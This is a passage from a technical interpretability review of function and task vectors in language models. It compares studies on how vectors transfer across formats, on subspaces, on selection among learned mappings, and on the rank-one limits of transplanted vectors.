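Similarity between two vectors is also a poor predictor of whether one can replace the other. *Steerable but Not Decodable* extracted vectors from eight wordings of each task and tested every vector on the other seven. After accounting for the task, a vector's cosine similarity to the vector for the new wording explained at most another 1.1% of the variation in accuracy. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, thousands of vector pairs had a similarity above 0.8 but an accuracy below 40%.

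### The same relation in different formats

A more demanding test keeps the relation the same and changes the language or type of question. *Causality ≠ Invariance* does this with seven relations, including antonyms, synonyms and translation. Each relation appears in question-and-answer prompts in English, question-and-answer prompts in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. The researchers tested four Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, on 50 prompts for each of the 21 combinations of relation and prompt type.

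They ranked the attention heads in two ways. One ranking used the causal indirect effect, as in the original function-vector method, but averaged it over all three formats. The other measured how consistently a head represents a relation:

$$\text{score}(a_{\ell j}) = \rho\big(\mathrm{RSM}_{\ell j},\ \mathrm{DM}\big)$$

The matrix $\mathrm{RSM}_{\ell j}$ contains the cosine similarity between the head's outputs for every pair of prompts. $\mathrm{DM}$ is the ideal pattern, with a 1 for each pair that shares a relation, whatever the format, and a 0 for every other pair. The rank correlation $\rho$ measures how well the two matrices agree. The researchers summed the outputs of the top heads in each ranking, calling the first sum a function vector and the second a concept vector.

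In Llama 3.1 70B, the function vectors grouped by question format. Those from the same format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90. But function vectors for the same relation had a similarity close to zero if one came from an open question and the other from multiple choice. The concept vectors grouped mainly by relation but still contained some information about format, with an average similarity of 0.55 within the same format.

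The function vectors grouped by format even when the model answered multiple-choice questions with the word itself instead of a letter, so the letter answers alone don't explain the grouping.

The vectors also had different effects on the paper's ambiguous prompts. One of these prompts began with antonyms, switched to English-to-French translation and ended with the query "salty". Without a vector, Llama 3.1 70B gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49% and the antonym "sweet" 2%. The table shows the tokens whose probability rose most with each antonym vector, in percentage points.

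| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English questions | sweet (+56) | sweet (+49) |
| French questions | su (+31), dou (+27) | sweet (+54) |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket (+53) | sweet (+35) |

The tokens "su" and "dou" begin "sucré" and "doux", which both mean "sweet", so the French function vector led to a French antonym. The multiple-choice vector mainly promoted the bracket before an answer's letter.

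In the larger models, function vectors from Spanish prompts promoted French answers almost as strongly as vectors from French prompts did. The researchers interpret this as a general signal for translation or for a foreign language. The translation vectors that Laiyk and colleagues tested had a similarly broad effect.

Concept vectors were more consistent across formats than function vectors, and the prompt still determined the output language. When the prompt combined Spanish antonyms with Spanish-to-English translation, a concept vector from English antonyms steered the model towards Spanish antonyms. However, concept vectors usually had a smaller effect than function vectors from the matching format, and almost none in zero-shot prompts. They seem able only to strengthen a task that the prompt already demonstrates.

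These results suggest that a function vector is closer to an instruction to give an antonym in a certain language and answer format than to an abstract symbol for "antonym". It doesn't depend on exact wording, though. *Steerable but Not Decodable* found that vectors transferred about as well between prompt styles, such as a question and a formula, as within one style. Those tests mostly changed the wording around an open-ended answer, which is a smaller change than switching to multiple choice.

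The near-zero similarity may also exaggerate the difference between formats. In a further test, *Causality ≠ Invariance* took a head's average output in one format and inserted it into prompts with mismatched examples in another. Outputs from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the right answer in English open questions by up to 23 percentage points, but the largest increase in the opposite direction was 2 points. The most effective heads were often those that made up the function vectors, and none of the top five was a concept-vector head in any combination of formats.

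The multiple-choice outputs must therefore have contained something useful for answering an open question. The researchers argue that if the vectors shared an abstract representation of the relation, they should be similar. But cosine similarity compares whole vectors, so a large component for the format could hide a smaller shared one for the relation.

The poster for *Causality ≠ Invariance* puts a question mark after the suggestion that models form abstract concepts but do not rely on them. That caution is reasonable, because replacing one head at a time could miss heads that matter only in combination, and the selection favoured heads that represent all seven relations at once. Concept-vector heads might be a backup that the model rarely needs. They might also detect a relation that other heads then apply, much like the detection and execution features in Gemma.

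### Smaller subspaces

If a large format component can hide information about a relation, it may help to examine only the part of the model's activity that lies in a subspace, which is the set of vectors you can make by combining a limited number of directions.

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, looked for one that contains word meanings in Llama 2 7B. They started from 80 attention heads that copy the meaning of a word, not its exact spelling. A head's weights determine what information it extracts from a hidden state, so the researchers added up the weight matrices of these heads and applied the result to the hidden states of individual words:

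$$L = \sum_{(\ell,j)} O_{\ell j} V_{\ell j}$$

The matrix $V_{\ell j}$ selects information from the hidden state, and $O_{\ell j}$ determines how the head writes it back. The researchers transformed hidden states with these matrices and tested sums such as Athens − Greece + China, which should give a vector close to the one for Beijing. The right word was the nearest neighbour 80% of the time with the transformed states and 47% of the time with the original ones. For capitals, the arithmetic was about as accurate as the model itself with five demonstrations. It worked just as well when the researchers kept only 256 of the 4,096 directions.

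The test was easier than ordinary prediction because the nearest neighbour was chosen only from the words in that task. Feucht and colleagues did not expect the method to work for opposites, which no fixed offset can produce. Their result concerns the representations of words, not function vectors, but it shows that hidden states can contain a clear relation between countries and capitals even when their overall geometry partly obscures it.

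Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, studied antonyms, synonyms, capitals and English–French translation, along with two other tasks, in six models. They collected hidden states from 200 prompts per task and found the 30 directions along which these varied most. For each direction and layer, they then tried to predict the position of the answer from the positions of the query and the separator between them:

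$$a = \alpha q + \beta s + \gamma$$

Here $a$, $q$ and $s$ are the positions of the answer, query and separator along one direction, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Unlike a fixed offset, this formula can represent opposites, because $\alpha$ can be negative. The researchers measured the fit with $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect prediction. They averaged the three best results for each model, and the table gives the range of these averages across the six models.

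| Task | $R^2$ | $R^2$ with answers shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.86–0.97 | 0.01–0.02 |
| Synonym | 0.80–0.97 | 0.01 |
| Country to capital | 0.89–0.99 | 0.01–0.02 |
| English to French | 0.65–0.97 | 0.01 |

The good fits do not show that the formula can find the right word, because each one predicts a single number and many words could have similar positions along that direction. The direction might also reflect something that all the tokens in one demonstration share, such as their place in the prompt. Shuffling the answers between demonstrations would destroy that pattern too, so the control cannot rule it out. A better control would compare demonstrations at the same place in different prompts.

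Lee and Vijayan also changed the hidden state at the last separator in five layers of four models. On the capitals task, changes along the three best-fitting directions altered the model's answer 72–100% of the time, compared with 0–25% for changes of the same size along the three worst-fitting directions. The model is evidently sensitive to the best-fitting directions, but a different answer does not show that the change affected the task specifically. They did not run this test on antonyms, synonyms or translation.

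### Readouts and interventions

Decoding, clustering and regression are all readouts, which measure a vector without changing it. A readout can find information that the model never uses, or miss information in a form that the method cannot read. An intervention changes the model's activity to test whether the answer changes, so it is better evidence that the model uses the information. The meaning of the vector can still be unclear after an intervention, as the edits by Lee and Vijayan show.

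*Steerable but Not Decodable* compares a readout with an intervention on 12 tasks in six models. It counts the readout as successful if the logit lens, applied to ordinary zero-shot prompts, ranks the right answer in the top ten tokens more than 10% of the time at some layer. It counts the intervention as successful if adding the vector gives more than 10% accuracy. Both succeeded in 58 of the 72 cases. The intervention succeeded without the readout in ten cases, including capitals in two models and synonyms in one. The readout succeeded without the intervention in three cases, none of which involved a mapping between single words and their meanings.

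The most striking case is capitals in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, where the readout gave the right answer at most 5.6% of the time, but adding the vector at layer 4 gave 88.0% accuracy. Accuracy with the vector averaged 66.5% over all eight prompt wordings.

The gap makes more sense given that the readout did best at the last layer, where the logit lens gives the model's own next-token predictions. The low score therefore means that the model would not have named the capital without the vector, which is why it needed the vector.

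The two measures also score answers differently. The readout counts an answer only if it is a likely next token, while the accuracy score counts it anywhere in the next five tokens. Even with the vector added, the readout detected at most 7.8% of the capitals. If that figure includes the last layer, the model must often have named the capital a few tokens later or begun it with a token other than the expected one.

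The researcher also used a stronger readout than the logit lens: a small neural network, called a probe, trained to predict the answer from hidden states and tested on new words. For capitals in the same model, the right answer was among the probe's top ten guesses 39.6% of the time, 27 percentage points more often than for a control probe trained on randomly reassigned answers. The best layer was the second of 32, so some information about the capital was available very early, in a form that the logit lens did not detect. For synonyms in the instruct version of Mistral, the probe did not do meaningfully better than its control.

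The control matters most when a task has few possible answers. When the task was to name an object's colour, probes had the right answer in their top ten 82–88% of the time, but the control probes did at least as well by guessing common colours. A probe for parts of speech could also appear to succeed by guessing common answers.

In Mistral's instruct version, adding the antonym vector made the answers readable through the logit lens. In Llama and Gemma, adding vectors had little effect on tasks where the logit lens had already failed. The paper suggests the vectors work by different mechanisms in these model families. A simpler possibility is that Mistral gives its answer immediately, while Llama and Gemma often write a few tokens first. Applying the logit lens at the token just before the answer would help distinguish the two explanations.

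## Choosing among mappings learned in training: theory and small trained models

The leading explanation for how one vector can specify a whole mapping is that the vector only selects one of many mappings learned in training and stored in the model's weights. Much of the support for this explanation comes from theory and from small models trained on artificial tasks, where researchers know exactly which tasks were in the training data.

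### The argument from unseen pairs

If a prompt gives the capitals of ten other countries and the model then answers "Lima" for Peru, that pair must come from its weights, because no general rule turns a country's name into the name of its capital.

For vectors averaged over many prompts, the argument applies only to held-out countries, because the 1,000 demonstrations used to compute a vector in Todd and colleagues' work could easily include every other country.

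Selecting a mapping takes very little information. If a model has learned $K$ equally likely tasks, picking one takes $\log_2 K$ bits. For example, if the correct output for "big" could be its antonym, a synonym, its French translation or its part of speech, two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the task. A thousand tasks would take about 10 bits and a million about 20.

Storing the word pairs takes far more information than choosing among learned mappings. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes up to 15.6 bits, so the 4,705 pairs in the English–French list could take about 73,000 bits. Matching 197 countries to a known list of 197 capitals takes about 1,220 bits.

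A GPT-J vector has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at the common precision of 16 bits per number, so the table of capitals could in principle fit in it. Early layers could write the whole table into the vector, and later layers could look up Peru there. The argument from unseen pairs does not rule this out, because it shows only that the pairs come from the weights, not at which layer the model retrieves them. But this would be a roundabout way to use knowledge already in the weights, and no study has found a mechanism for it.

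### Inferring a task and applying it

Han and colleagues adopt an earlier account of in-context learning that uses a formula from Bayesian statistics:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, z)\, p(z \mid D)\, dz$$

Here $D$ is the set of demonstrations, $x$ is the query, $y$ is a possible answer and $z$ is a possible task. Inferring the task means computing $p(z \mid D)$, the probability of each task given the demonstrations. Applying the task means computing $p(y \mid x, z)$, the probability of the answer if the task is $z$. The integral averages the predictions for all tasks, weighted by $p(z \mid D)$. With a finite list of tasks, it is a sum.

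Suppose a model has learned only two tasks, copying a word and translating it into French, and initially gives them equal probability. The first demonstration, "table → table", fits both tasks because the French word is the same. Say copying produces this output with probability 1 and translation with probability 0.8. The probability of copying is then 1/(1 + 0.8), or 0.56, and that of translation is 0.44. For the query "cat", the model should give "cat" a probability of 0.56 and "chat" a probability of 0.44 × 0.8, or about 0.36. A second demonstration, "dog → chien", rules out copying, and the probability of "chat" rises to 0.8.

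The demonstrations change only the probabilities of the two tasks. What the model has learned about French, including the 0.8, stays the same. This is the selection account in mathematical form, with the task vector representing $p(z \mid D)$ or just the most probable task.

The formula assumes that the demonstrations affect the answer only through the task. Hendel and colleagues make the same assumption when they divide in-context learning into two stages. The formula describes which predictions are best but not how a model arrives at them, so a model could make those predictions without gathering its information about the task into one vector.

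### A theory of task vectors as additions

*Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a very simple transformer can learn to answer by adding a task vector to the query. It builds on Merullo and colleagues' finding that adding one vector can turn "Poland" into "Warsaw".

In the theory, each task $k$ has a vector $a_k$, which might stand for "capital", and a second vector $b_k$, which tells one item from another. Leaving out noise and the other meanings of a word, a query $x$ and its answer $y$ are

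$$x = 0.1\,a_k \pm b_k, \qquad y = a_k \pm b_k$$

with the same sign in both. All the vectors $a_k$ and $b_k$ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Adding $a_k$ to the query gives $1.1\,a_k \pm b_k$, and the model outputs the word whose vector best matches this sum. With all word vectors scaled to the same length, the correct answer scores 1.48 and the query word 1.10, so the model gives the answer. Without the addition, the query word would score 1.00 and the answer 0.78, so the model would repeat the query. GPT-J did exactly this on the "next item" task when it had no function vector.

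The theory assumes knowledge of the individual pairs. A country and its capital have the same $\pm b_k$, so the word vectors link them before the model reads a prompt, and the model only has to learn how to find $a_k$.

How accurately the model retrieves $a_k$ depends on its training data. The model has one attention layer, followed by a step that normalises the attention output and then adds the query. After training on question-and-answer sentences, which contain a word for the task, it retrieves $a_k$ almost exactly, and its error can become as small as desired. After training on lists of demonstrations, the retrieved vector also includes some of the item vectors $b_k$, because the earlier words in a list carry item vectors of their own, unlike the words before the query in a question. A substantial error therefore remains, and in a simulation it stayed at about 0.2.

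The theory also covers prompts that fit more than one task. The model then probably retrieves a weighted sum of the task vectors:

$$v \approx \sum_k w_k\,a_k, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

Bu and colleagues compare the weights $w_k$ to the task probabilities in the Bayesian formula.

These results depend on strong assumptions. In the basic version, each task has only two pairs, one for each sign of $b_k$. The proof extends to new words only if they follow the same pattern. The theory also assumes that queries and answers have different kinds of vector, which suits countries and capitals better than antonyms, where "hot" can be a query or an answer. The group limits the theory to some factual tasks with single-token answers.

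### When separate task representations form

Bu and colleagues built separate task vectors into their theory. Han and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch to see whether such vectors would form on their own.

The tasks used linear regression, in which the output is a weighted sum of the numbers in the input. Each input was a list of 16 random numbers. Only four of the weights were nonzero, and their positions defined the task. The four tasks had no positions in common. The values of the weights changed from prompt to prompt, so the model had to infer them from the examples. If it had learned which four positions mattered, about four examples could be enough; otherwise it might need 16.

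At first, the hidden states for all four tasks overlapped, and the model's errors resembled those of a method that considers all 16 positions. Then the hidden states for one task separated from the rest, and at the same time the model began to solve that task with the more efficient four-position method. Later the other three tasks separated too, and the model solved all four efficiently.

To test whether the model used these representations, the group replaced hidden states at layer 5 with the average for one of the tasks. In the fully trained model, the average for the correct task reduced the error, and the average for any other task increased it considerably. Partway through training, when three of the tasks still overlapped, swapping averages among those three did not increase the error. The method the model used evidently depended on where the hidden state lay.

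The model did not always learn separate representations for different tasks. When the group gave some tasks positions in common, their representations still overlapped at the end of training. In another experiment, a model trained on four types of regression learned three of them well without forming clearly separate representations. Removing attention heads one at a time showed that these three depended on many of the same heads, so the model was probably using one algorithm for all three.

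A model may therefore form distinct task vectors only when it has to do different things with the same input. Word mappings often require this. For example, the correct answer for "France" is "Paris" in one task and "French" in another, and no single procedure gives both.

In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025; not the group that trained task vectors directly) studied which conditions help a transferable vector form. They trained small transformers on artificial tasks, then transplanted hidden states much as Hendel and colleagues did.

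A three-layer model formed usable vectors for linear regression. With a transplanted vector, its mean squared error was about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random guessing. It did somewhat better when given the examples themselves. This worked only when each input was followed directly by its output. When the researchers put a separator between them, as in the prompts of Hendel and colleagues, they found no sign of a task vector. They suggest that large language models have already learned what a separator such as an arrow means and summarise the task at that position, whereas nothing leads a small model trained from scratch to do so.

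In deeper models, information about the task tended to spread over several layers. As examples were added to the prompt, the vectors were often clearest at about the point where the model's predictions stopped improving, then became less distinct.

One of the group's tasks comes closer to word mapping. The vocabulary is the numbers from 0 to 999, and each task maps a number $x$ to

$$f(x) = (a x + b) \bmod 1000$$

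where $a$ is 1, 2 or 3 and $b$ is 0, 1 or 2. This gives nine fixed mappings, so choosing one takes about 3.2 bits. A six-layer model formed a vector for this task, most often in layer 5. In an eight-layer model, however, transplants worked hardly better than chance, although the model could do the task from examples.

The group then added a second training goal of answering a query without examples after receiving a hidden state from a prompt that had them. Transplanting a hidden state now worked nearly as well as giving examples, if the state came from a middle or late layer. Accuracy with ordinary prompts stayed about the same.

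The selection account explains why one vector can be enough, but not why a model would encode its choice of task in one vector. The eight-layer model could choose among nine mappings without encoding the choice that way.

### Recognising a known task and learning a new one

The selection account applies only to tasks the model already knows. Researchers often contrast selecting a known task with learning a new one from the prompt, although they define the boundary differently.

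*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* uses a distinction that Pan and colleagues made in 2023. Task recognition means identifying the set of possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative". Task learning means using the examples to work out which answer goes with which input. The study found that largely different attention heads are responsible for the two in Llama 3 8B and other models. Recognition heads move the hidden state towards the possible answers as a group, and learning heads then move it towards the correct one. Induction heads were mostly recognition heads.

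The tests covered classification tasks, such as classifying film reviews, not word mappings. But the distinction fits the wrong capitals from GPT-2 small, where the vector conveyed that the answer should be a capital but the model failed to match it to the country.

Two studies from 2026 instead contrast tasks that were included in a model's training with tasks that were not. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, which are random sequences in which the probabilities for the next item depend only on the current one. Each chain had ten possible items and its own table of probabilities, and they varied the number of chains, $K$.

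The model could predict the next item in two ways. It could identify which of the $K$ chains had produced the sequence and use that chain's table, stored in its weights. Or it could count how often each item had followed the current one earlier in the sequence, which also works for new chains. Identifying a known chain takes less data but requires the model to memorise all the tables.

With few chains, the model memorised them. Its first layer extracted pairs of neighbouring items, and the second attention layer pooled these into a representation of the chain, which the researchers call a task vector. The last feed-forward layer combined this vector with the current item to make a prediction. With many chains, the model instead developed an induction head and counted. With an intermediate number, it first learned to count and later in training switched to memorised tables.

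Gibson and colleagues find two thresholds in the number of chains. Below the first, the model learns the memorising circuit before the counting circuit can form. Above the second, the model never switches to memorising, apparently because it cannot reliably encode and retrieve so many chains.

The memorising model is a good small-scale example of the selection account, because its weights store a set of lookup tables and a vector determines which one the model uses. It also suggests a limit to the account, since a model can only select from mappings it has stored.

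Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, found both strategies in one model. They trained small transformers on biased dice, linear regression and Markov chains. In each experiment, three main tasks made up 90% of the training data, and up to about a thousand minor tasks shared the rest. They defined a task vector as the average hidden state for a task minus the average for all tasks. For the main tasks, hidden states in the middle layers closely followed

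$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_{k} \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t}$$

where $\mu_t$ is the average hidden state at position $t$, $\theta_k$ is the vector for task $k$, and $\nu_{s_t}$ depends only on the current token $s_t$. The weights $\beta_{t,k}$ add up to 1.

For separate models trained on three tasks, the researchers could calculate the correct Bayesian probability of each task from the sequence so far. The weights on the task vectors stayed close to these probabilities as the sequence grew. When the researchers set the weights to other values, the predictions moved most of the way towards the corresponding mixture of tasks. This is strong evidence that such a model can implement the Bayesian formula by mixing task vectors, at least with three tasks.

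### Why a small task space cannot hold every new task

Representing new tasks requires more dimensions. Three task vectors that add up to zero lie in one plane, and so do all their mixtures. But a six-sided die can be biased in five independent ways, since its six probabilities must add up to 1, and a two-dimensional plane cannot represent all these biases both accurately and smoothly.

Yan and colleagues prove a general version of this:

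$$\text{greatest distance from the task space} \;\ge\; \frac{c-\delta}{L} - \frac{C}{2^{\,d_0/k_\star}-1}$$

Here $k_\star$ is the dimension of the task space, and $d_0$ is the number of independent ways the correct predictions vary between new tasks. The prediction error is at most $\delta$, and $L$ limits how quickly predictions can change with the hidden state. The constants $c$ and $C$ depend on the set of tasks. When $d_0$ is much larger than $k_\star$, the last term is close to zero, so an accurate model must place some new tasks outside the task space.

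Without the smoothness condition, a model could pack many tasks into tiny differences between hidden states. The theorem doesn't determine where the model represents new tasks. In the experiments, the hidden states for new tasks moved into directions almost at right angles to the task space, but only when training included many minor tasks.

To test whether the model needed both sets of directions, the group removed them one at a time. In the middle layers of the Markov-chain model, removing the task space eliminated all the benefit of context on the main tasks but only 13% of it on new ones. Removing a small set of directions outside the task space eliminated nearly 100% of the benefit on new tasks and 2% on the main ones.

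More varied training made the models rely more on learning new tasks. The group attributes this shift to less data for each minor task, because it disappeared when they kept that amount constant. Making the model wider only delayed the shift. Gibson and colleagues attribute their upper threshold to limits on what the model can represent. The experiments differ in several ways, so both explanations could be right.

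The theorem suggests that a few directions can be enough to choose among word relations learned in training, such as "antonym" and "capital", but not to specify arbitrary new word pairs. Each new pair can be chosen independently of the others, so a set of them can vary in many more ways than the choice of relation.

### From artificial tasks to word knowledge

Dice, regression and Markov chains may have little to do with knowing that "cold" is the opposite of "hot". A model doing regression estimates new numbers from the examples, while a model doing a word mapping retrieves one of thousands of facts that it learned from ordinary text. Natural text also has no fixed list of tasks with known probabilities, so researchers cannot check a language model against the correct Bayesian answer.

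In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a small model trained from scratch did not form a task vector in the separator format, which works well in large language models. This makes the objection more serious, because small and large models may form their vectors differently, even if the vectors look similar in the end.

Among the artificial tasks, memorised Markov chains and the nine number mappings are closer to word mappings than the regression experiments, because both involve choosing among fixed mappings, as the selection account requires. In the regression experiments, the model must still estimate weights after identifying the task.

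Yan and colleagues also studied a case where task vectors do not work. They hid a string of balanced brackets in random tokens and treated the string as the task. The model had to remember the brackets seen so far, and its hidden states did not settle into a fixed vector for each task plus a contribution from recent tokens. The researchers do not know which kinds of natural data allow hidden states to be separated this way. Word-pair prompts are a promising case, because once the relation is clear, the answer depends on the query, not on the order of the earlier pairs.

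The artificial experiments are therefore best read as showing that a vector can select a mapping, and when this tends to arise. Only tests on language models can show whether they do the same with words.

### Word tasks in pretrained models

Yan and colleagues looked for the same geometry in 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used 12 word tasks from Todd and colleagues, including antonyms, synonyms, capitals and translation, and paired each one with an unnatural task. Some of the unnatural tasks changed the query, for example by doubling it ("run → runrun"), and others required the usual answer spelled backwards.

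With 20 demonstrations, the space spanned by the 12 familiar task vectors accounted for 51–70% of the variation in hidden states on the familiar tasks. On the unnatural tasks, it accounted for at most 12% in 11 of the models. The exception was Gemma 3 4B, at 41%, but its hidden states share a large component that also appears with ordinary prose.

The group then fitted the weights on five of the familiar task vectors and checked whether the largest weight belonged to the right task. It was the right task about as often as expected by chance after one demonstration, at least 97% of the time after four, and every time after 20. An ideal observer choosing among those five tasks could often identify the right one from a single demonstration, so the models either needed more demonstrations to identify the task or represented it differently at first.

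This fits the selection account, but it is not a strong test. The researchers built the space from the familiar tasks, so those tasks were bound to fit it better. A familiar task left out of the 12 might also lie outside the space. Some of the unnatural tasks may not be new to the models either, because changing letters is common in text about spelling. Yan and colleagues describe their evidence from pretrained models as observational and leave interventions to future work.

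The weights can also identify the task when the model performs it poorly. They identified it perfectly in Llama 3 8B, although the model's median accuracy with 20 demonstrations was only 8%. An accuracy that low may reflect a scoring problem, since the closely related Llama 3.1 8B did well on antonyms in other tests.

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, did intervene. Their theory extends selection from a list of separate tasks to a continuous family. In a linear regression with $d$ input numbers, they assume that the weights that define a task satisfy

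$$w = U\beta$$

where $U$ contains $r$ fixed directions and $\beta$ gives the task's position along them. If $r$ is much smaller than $d$, the examples only have to determine $r$ numbers. The main error in estimating the task then depends on $r$, with a separate error from irrelevant directions that happen to correlate with the relevant ones. The researchers therefore expected a language model to keep its information about related tasks in a small subspace.

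They tested this in Llama 3 8B on 34 factual relations, including country to capital. With 12 demonstrations, the model scored 66.0% on prompts with consistent pairs and 40.0% on corrupted ones, such as those with shuffled answers. They then copied part of the hidden state at layer 30 from the consistent prompt into the corrupted one. Copying 73 of the 4,096 dimensions raised accuracy to 60.5%, recovering 78.8% of the lost accuracy. Copying all the other dimensions instead had no effect.

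The experiment used layer 30 of a 32-layer model, where the hidden state from the consistent prompt probably already contains the answer, because the query is the same in both prompts. Tang and colleagues also chose the 73 dimensions for their relationship to the target outputs. The experiment may therefore have transferred the answer "Lima" rather than the relation "give the capital". In another test, they copied the subspace from a prompt about a different relation, and the model gave that relation's answer 58.8% of the time. This could also have transferred the answer, since the prompts were about the same entity. Transplanting the subspace to a different query at a much earlier layer would be a better test.

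### A challenge from antonyms in GPT-2

*Rules Amortize, Pairings Don't* (Jhingran, 2026) reports results that partly support and partly conflict with the selection account. The experiments used GPT-2-large (0.8 billion parameters) and GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion). The tasks were antonyms and four pairs of word forms in both directions, such as present to past and past to present.

Jhingran trained one vector per task and also a small network that takes the query and a summary of ten demonstrations and calculates what to add to the hidden state. The language model's weights stayed fixed. No test pair appeared in training, even in reverse. The table gives some results for GPT-2-large.

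| Task | One trained vector | Trained network | Ten demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present to past | 65% | 82% | 82% |
| Past to present | 62% | 89% | 18% |
| Plural to singular | 57% | 66% | 25% |
| Antonym | 42% | 30% | 70% |

The second and third rows support the selection account. One fixed vector cannot store the present tense of verbs it was not trained on, yet GPT-2-large gave the right form 62% of the time with the vector, compared with 18% with demonstrations. The model must already have been able to do most of the task, and the demonstrations failed to trigger that ability.

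The antonym result is harder to explain. Jhingran argues that word forms follow rules, which a vector can trigger, whereas antonyms are arbitrary pairs. The paper connects this with a theoretical limit on single vectors from *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*. But GPT-2-large gave the right antonym 70% of the time with demonstrations, so it had most of the pairs in its weights. If a vector only has to select a stored mapping, its accuracy should have been higher than 42%.

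The lack of a rule cannot fully explain the difficulty, because vectors work well for antonyms in Llama 3.1 8B and for capitals in GPT-J, and capitals don't follow a rule either. The difficulty may be specific to GPT-2, where extracted task vectors scored at most 10% on every task. The training data may also have been too limited, since there were only 160 antonym pairs in all. Doubling the network's width and training time barely helped, but neither change added any pairs.

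The network also failed on tasks it had not been trained on. When Jhingran trained it on three tasks and tested it on a fourth, it scored between 0% and 3%. It had learned to choose among its training tasks, but not to turn demonstrations of a new task into a useful signal, even when GPT-2 could do that task.

### The missing test with invented pairs

If the selection account is right, a transplanted vector should be able to carry familiar relations but not invented pairings. None of these studies tests this with a transplant in a large model. Antonyms are a familiar relation, so they can't show what happens with invented pairings, and Yan and colleagues only measured hidden states.

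A test could use random pairs such as "cup → river, lamp → horse". These pairs imply no answer for a new word, so the query would have to be a word from the demonstrations, such as "cup". Given the full prompt, a model could find "river" by copying. Researchers could then extract a vector from the same demonstrations with a different query, and insert it into a zero-shot prompt with "cup". If the vector only selects among stored mappings, the model should fail to produce "river", but the same procedure should succeed with familiar pairs, such as countries and capitals.

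Success with invented pairs would show that a vector can also carry new pairs from the prompt. A vector has enough room for a few, since ten arbitrary answers take at most about 156 bits. Failure would therefore mean that the model does not encode such pairs in the vector in a form that later layers can use, not that the vector is too small.

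## The single-example theory and mappings that run in both directions

The selection account does not specify what form a task vector takes or how later layers use it. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* proposes that a transplanted vector acts as a single demonstration that combines all the demonstrations in the original prompt. The researchers call this the linear combination conjecture, and in the ICLR version of the paper they call such vectors "representative demonstrations". If they are right, a single vector should fail on some simple word tasks that a model can learn from ten demonstrations.

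### Blending ten demonstrations into one

The theory treats in-context learning as linear regression. Each input is a vector $x$, each output is $y = Wx$, and the matrix $W$ changes from prompt to prompt. The model is a transformer with a simplified, linear form of attention. Earlier theoretical work had shown that one layer of such a model can carry out one step of gradient descent, which estimates $W$ from $n$ demonstrations as

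$$W' = \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i^\top = YX^\top$$

up to a constant. The columns of $X$ and $Y$ are the inputs and outputs of the demonstrations. For a query $x$, the model then predicts

$$W'x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i \cdot x)\, y_i$$

so each demonstration's output counts in proportion to how similar its input is to the query.

The researchers added an empty token between each input and output to represent the arrow. They proved that at some critical points of the training loss, where the loss is locally flat, the first layer stores a weighted sum of the demonstrations at each arrow. At the last arrow, the sum has an input part $X\beta$ and an output part $Y\beta$. The list $\beta$ contains one weight per demonstration, which depends on the demonstration's position, not its content.

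In a zero-shot prompt, this transplanted sum is the only demonstration the model has. Its estimate of $W$ becomes

$$W' = Y\beta\,(X\beta)^\top$$

Good evidence supports the first half of the theory, that the vector is a weighted sum. Wang and colleagues found that a function vector closely matches a weighted sum of vectors from the separate demonstrations. The researchers who proposed the conjecture also found that, at layer 12 of a large language model, the attention links that mattered most for the answer ran from the final arrow to the outputs of all the demonstrations. Transplants worked best at layer 13.

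It is less certain that later layers treat this sum like a demonstration. The researchers tested this in small linear models, where a transplanted vector performed about as well as one ordinary demonstration. But they used only tasks in which a single demonstration can in principle reveal the direction of every answer, so the test could not show whether a vector fails on tasks that require several demonstrations.

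The theory does explain why GPT-J's capitals vector decodes to city names, since half of a blended demonstration is a blend of outputs, which here are capital cities. It explains the antonym vector less well, because a blend of antonyms should decode to ordinary adjectives, but the vector's top tokens included "counterpart" and "negate".

### Why a blended demonstration cannot swap words

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. With ten separate demonstrations, $W'$ can have a rank of up to ten. With one blended demonstration, the rank is one, because

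$$W'x = (X\beta \cdot x)\, Y\beta$$

The part in brackets is a single number, so the query can change the length of the predicted vector or reverse its sign, but the prediction always lies along $Y\beta$.

This rules out most swaps. Suppose a rank-one matrix $W$ turns $x$ into $y$ and $y$ back into $x$, and neither is zero. Both are outputs of $W$, so they lie along the same line, and $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Then

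$$x = Wy = cWx = cy = c^2x$$

so $c$ is either 1 or −1. The only possible swaps are $y = x$, where nothing changes, and $y = -x$, where the vector is reversed.

The rank-one limit is on what a single vector can make the model do, while Yan and colleagues proved a limit on how many new tasks fit into a small space of task vectors.

### Two-way tasks in Llama 7B

To test the prediction, the researchers built two-way tasks, which mix a mapping with its inverse. They call these bijection tasks. In the prompt "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", for example, the model has to switch the case of each letter. Every query still has one correct answer.

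The table gives some results for Llama 7B with ten demonstrations. The first two columns of figures are for vectors taken from prompts that show only one direction, and the last two are for mixed prompts.

| Task | Vector, first to second | Vector, second to first | Mixed, demonstrations | Mixed, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case and upper case | 91% | 99% | 100% | 55% |
| Present and "-ing" form | 95% | 97% | 80% | 41% |
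| Singular and plural | 78% | 89% | 76% | 51% |
| Present and past | 91% | 96% | 52% | 33% |
| English and Italian | 78% | 74% | 70% | 47% |
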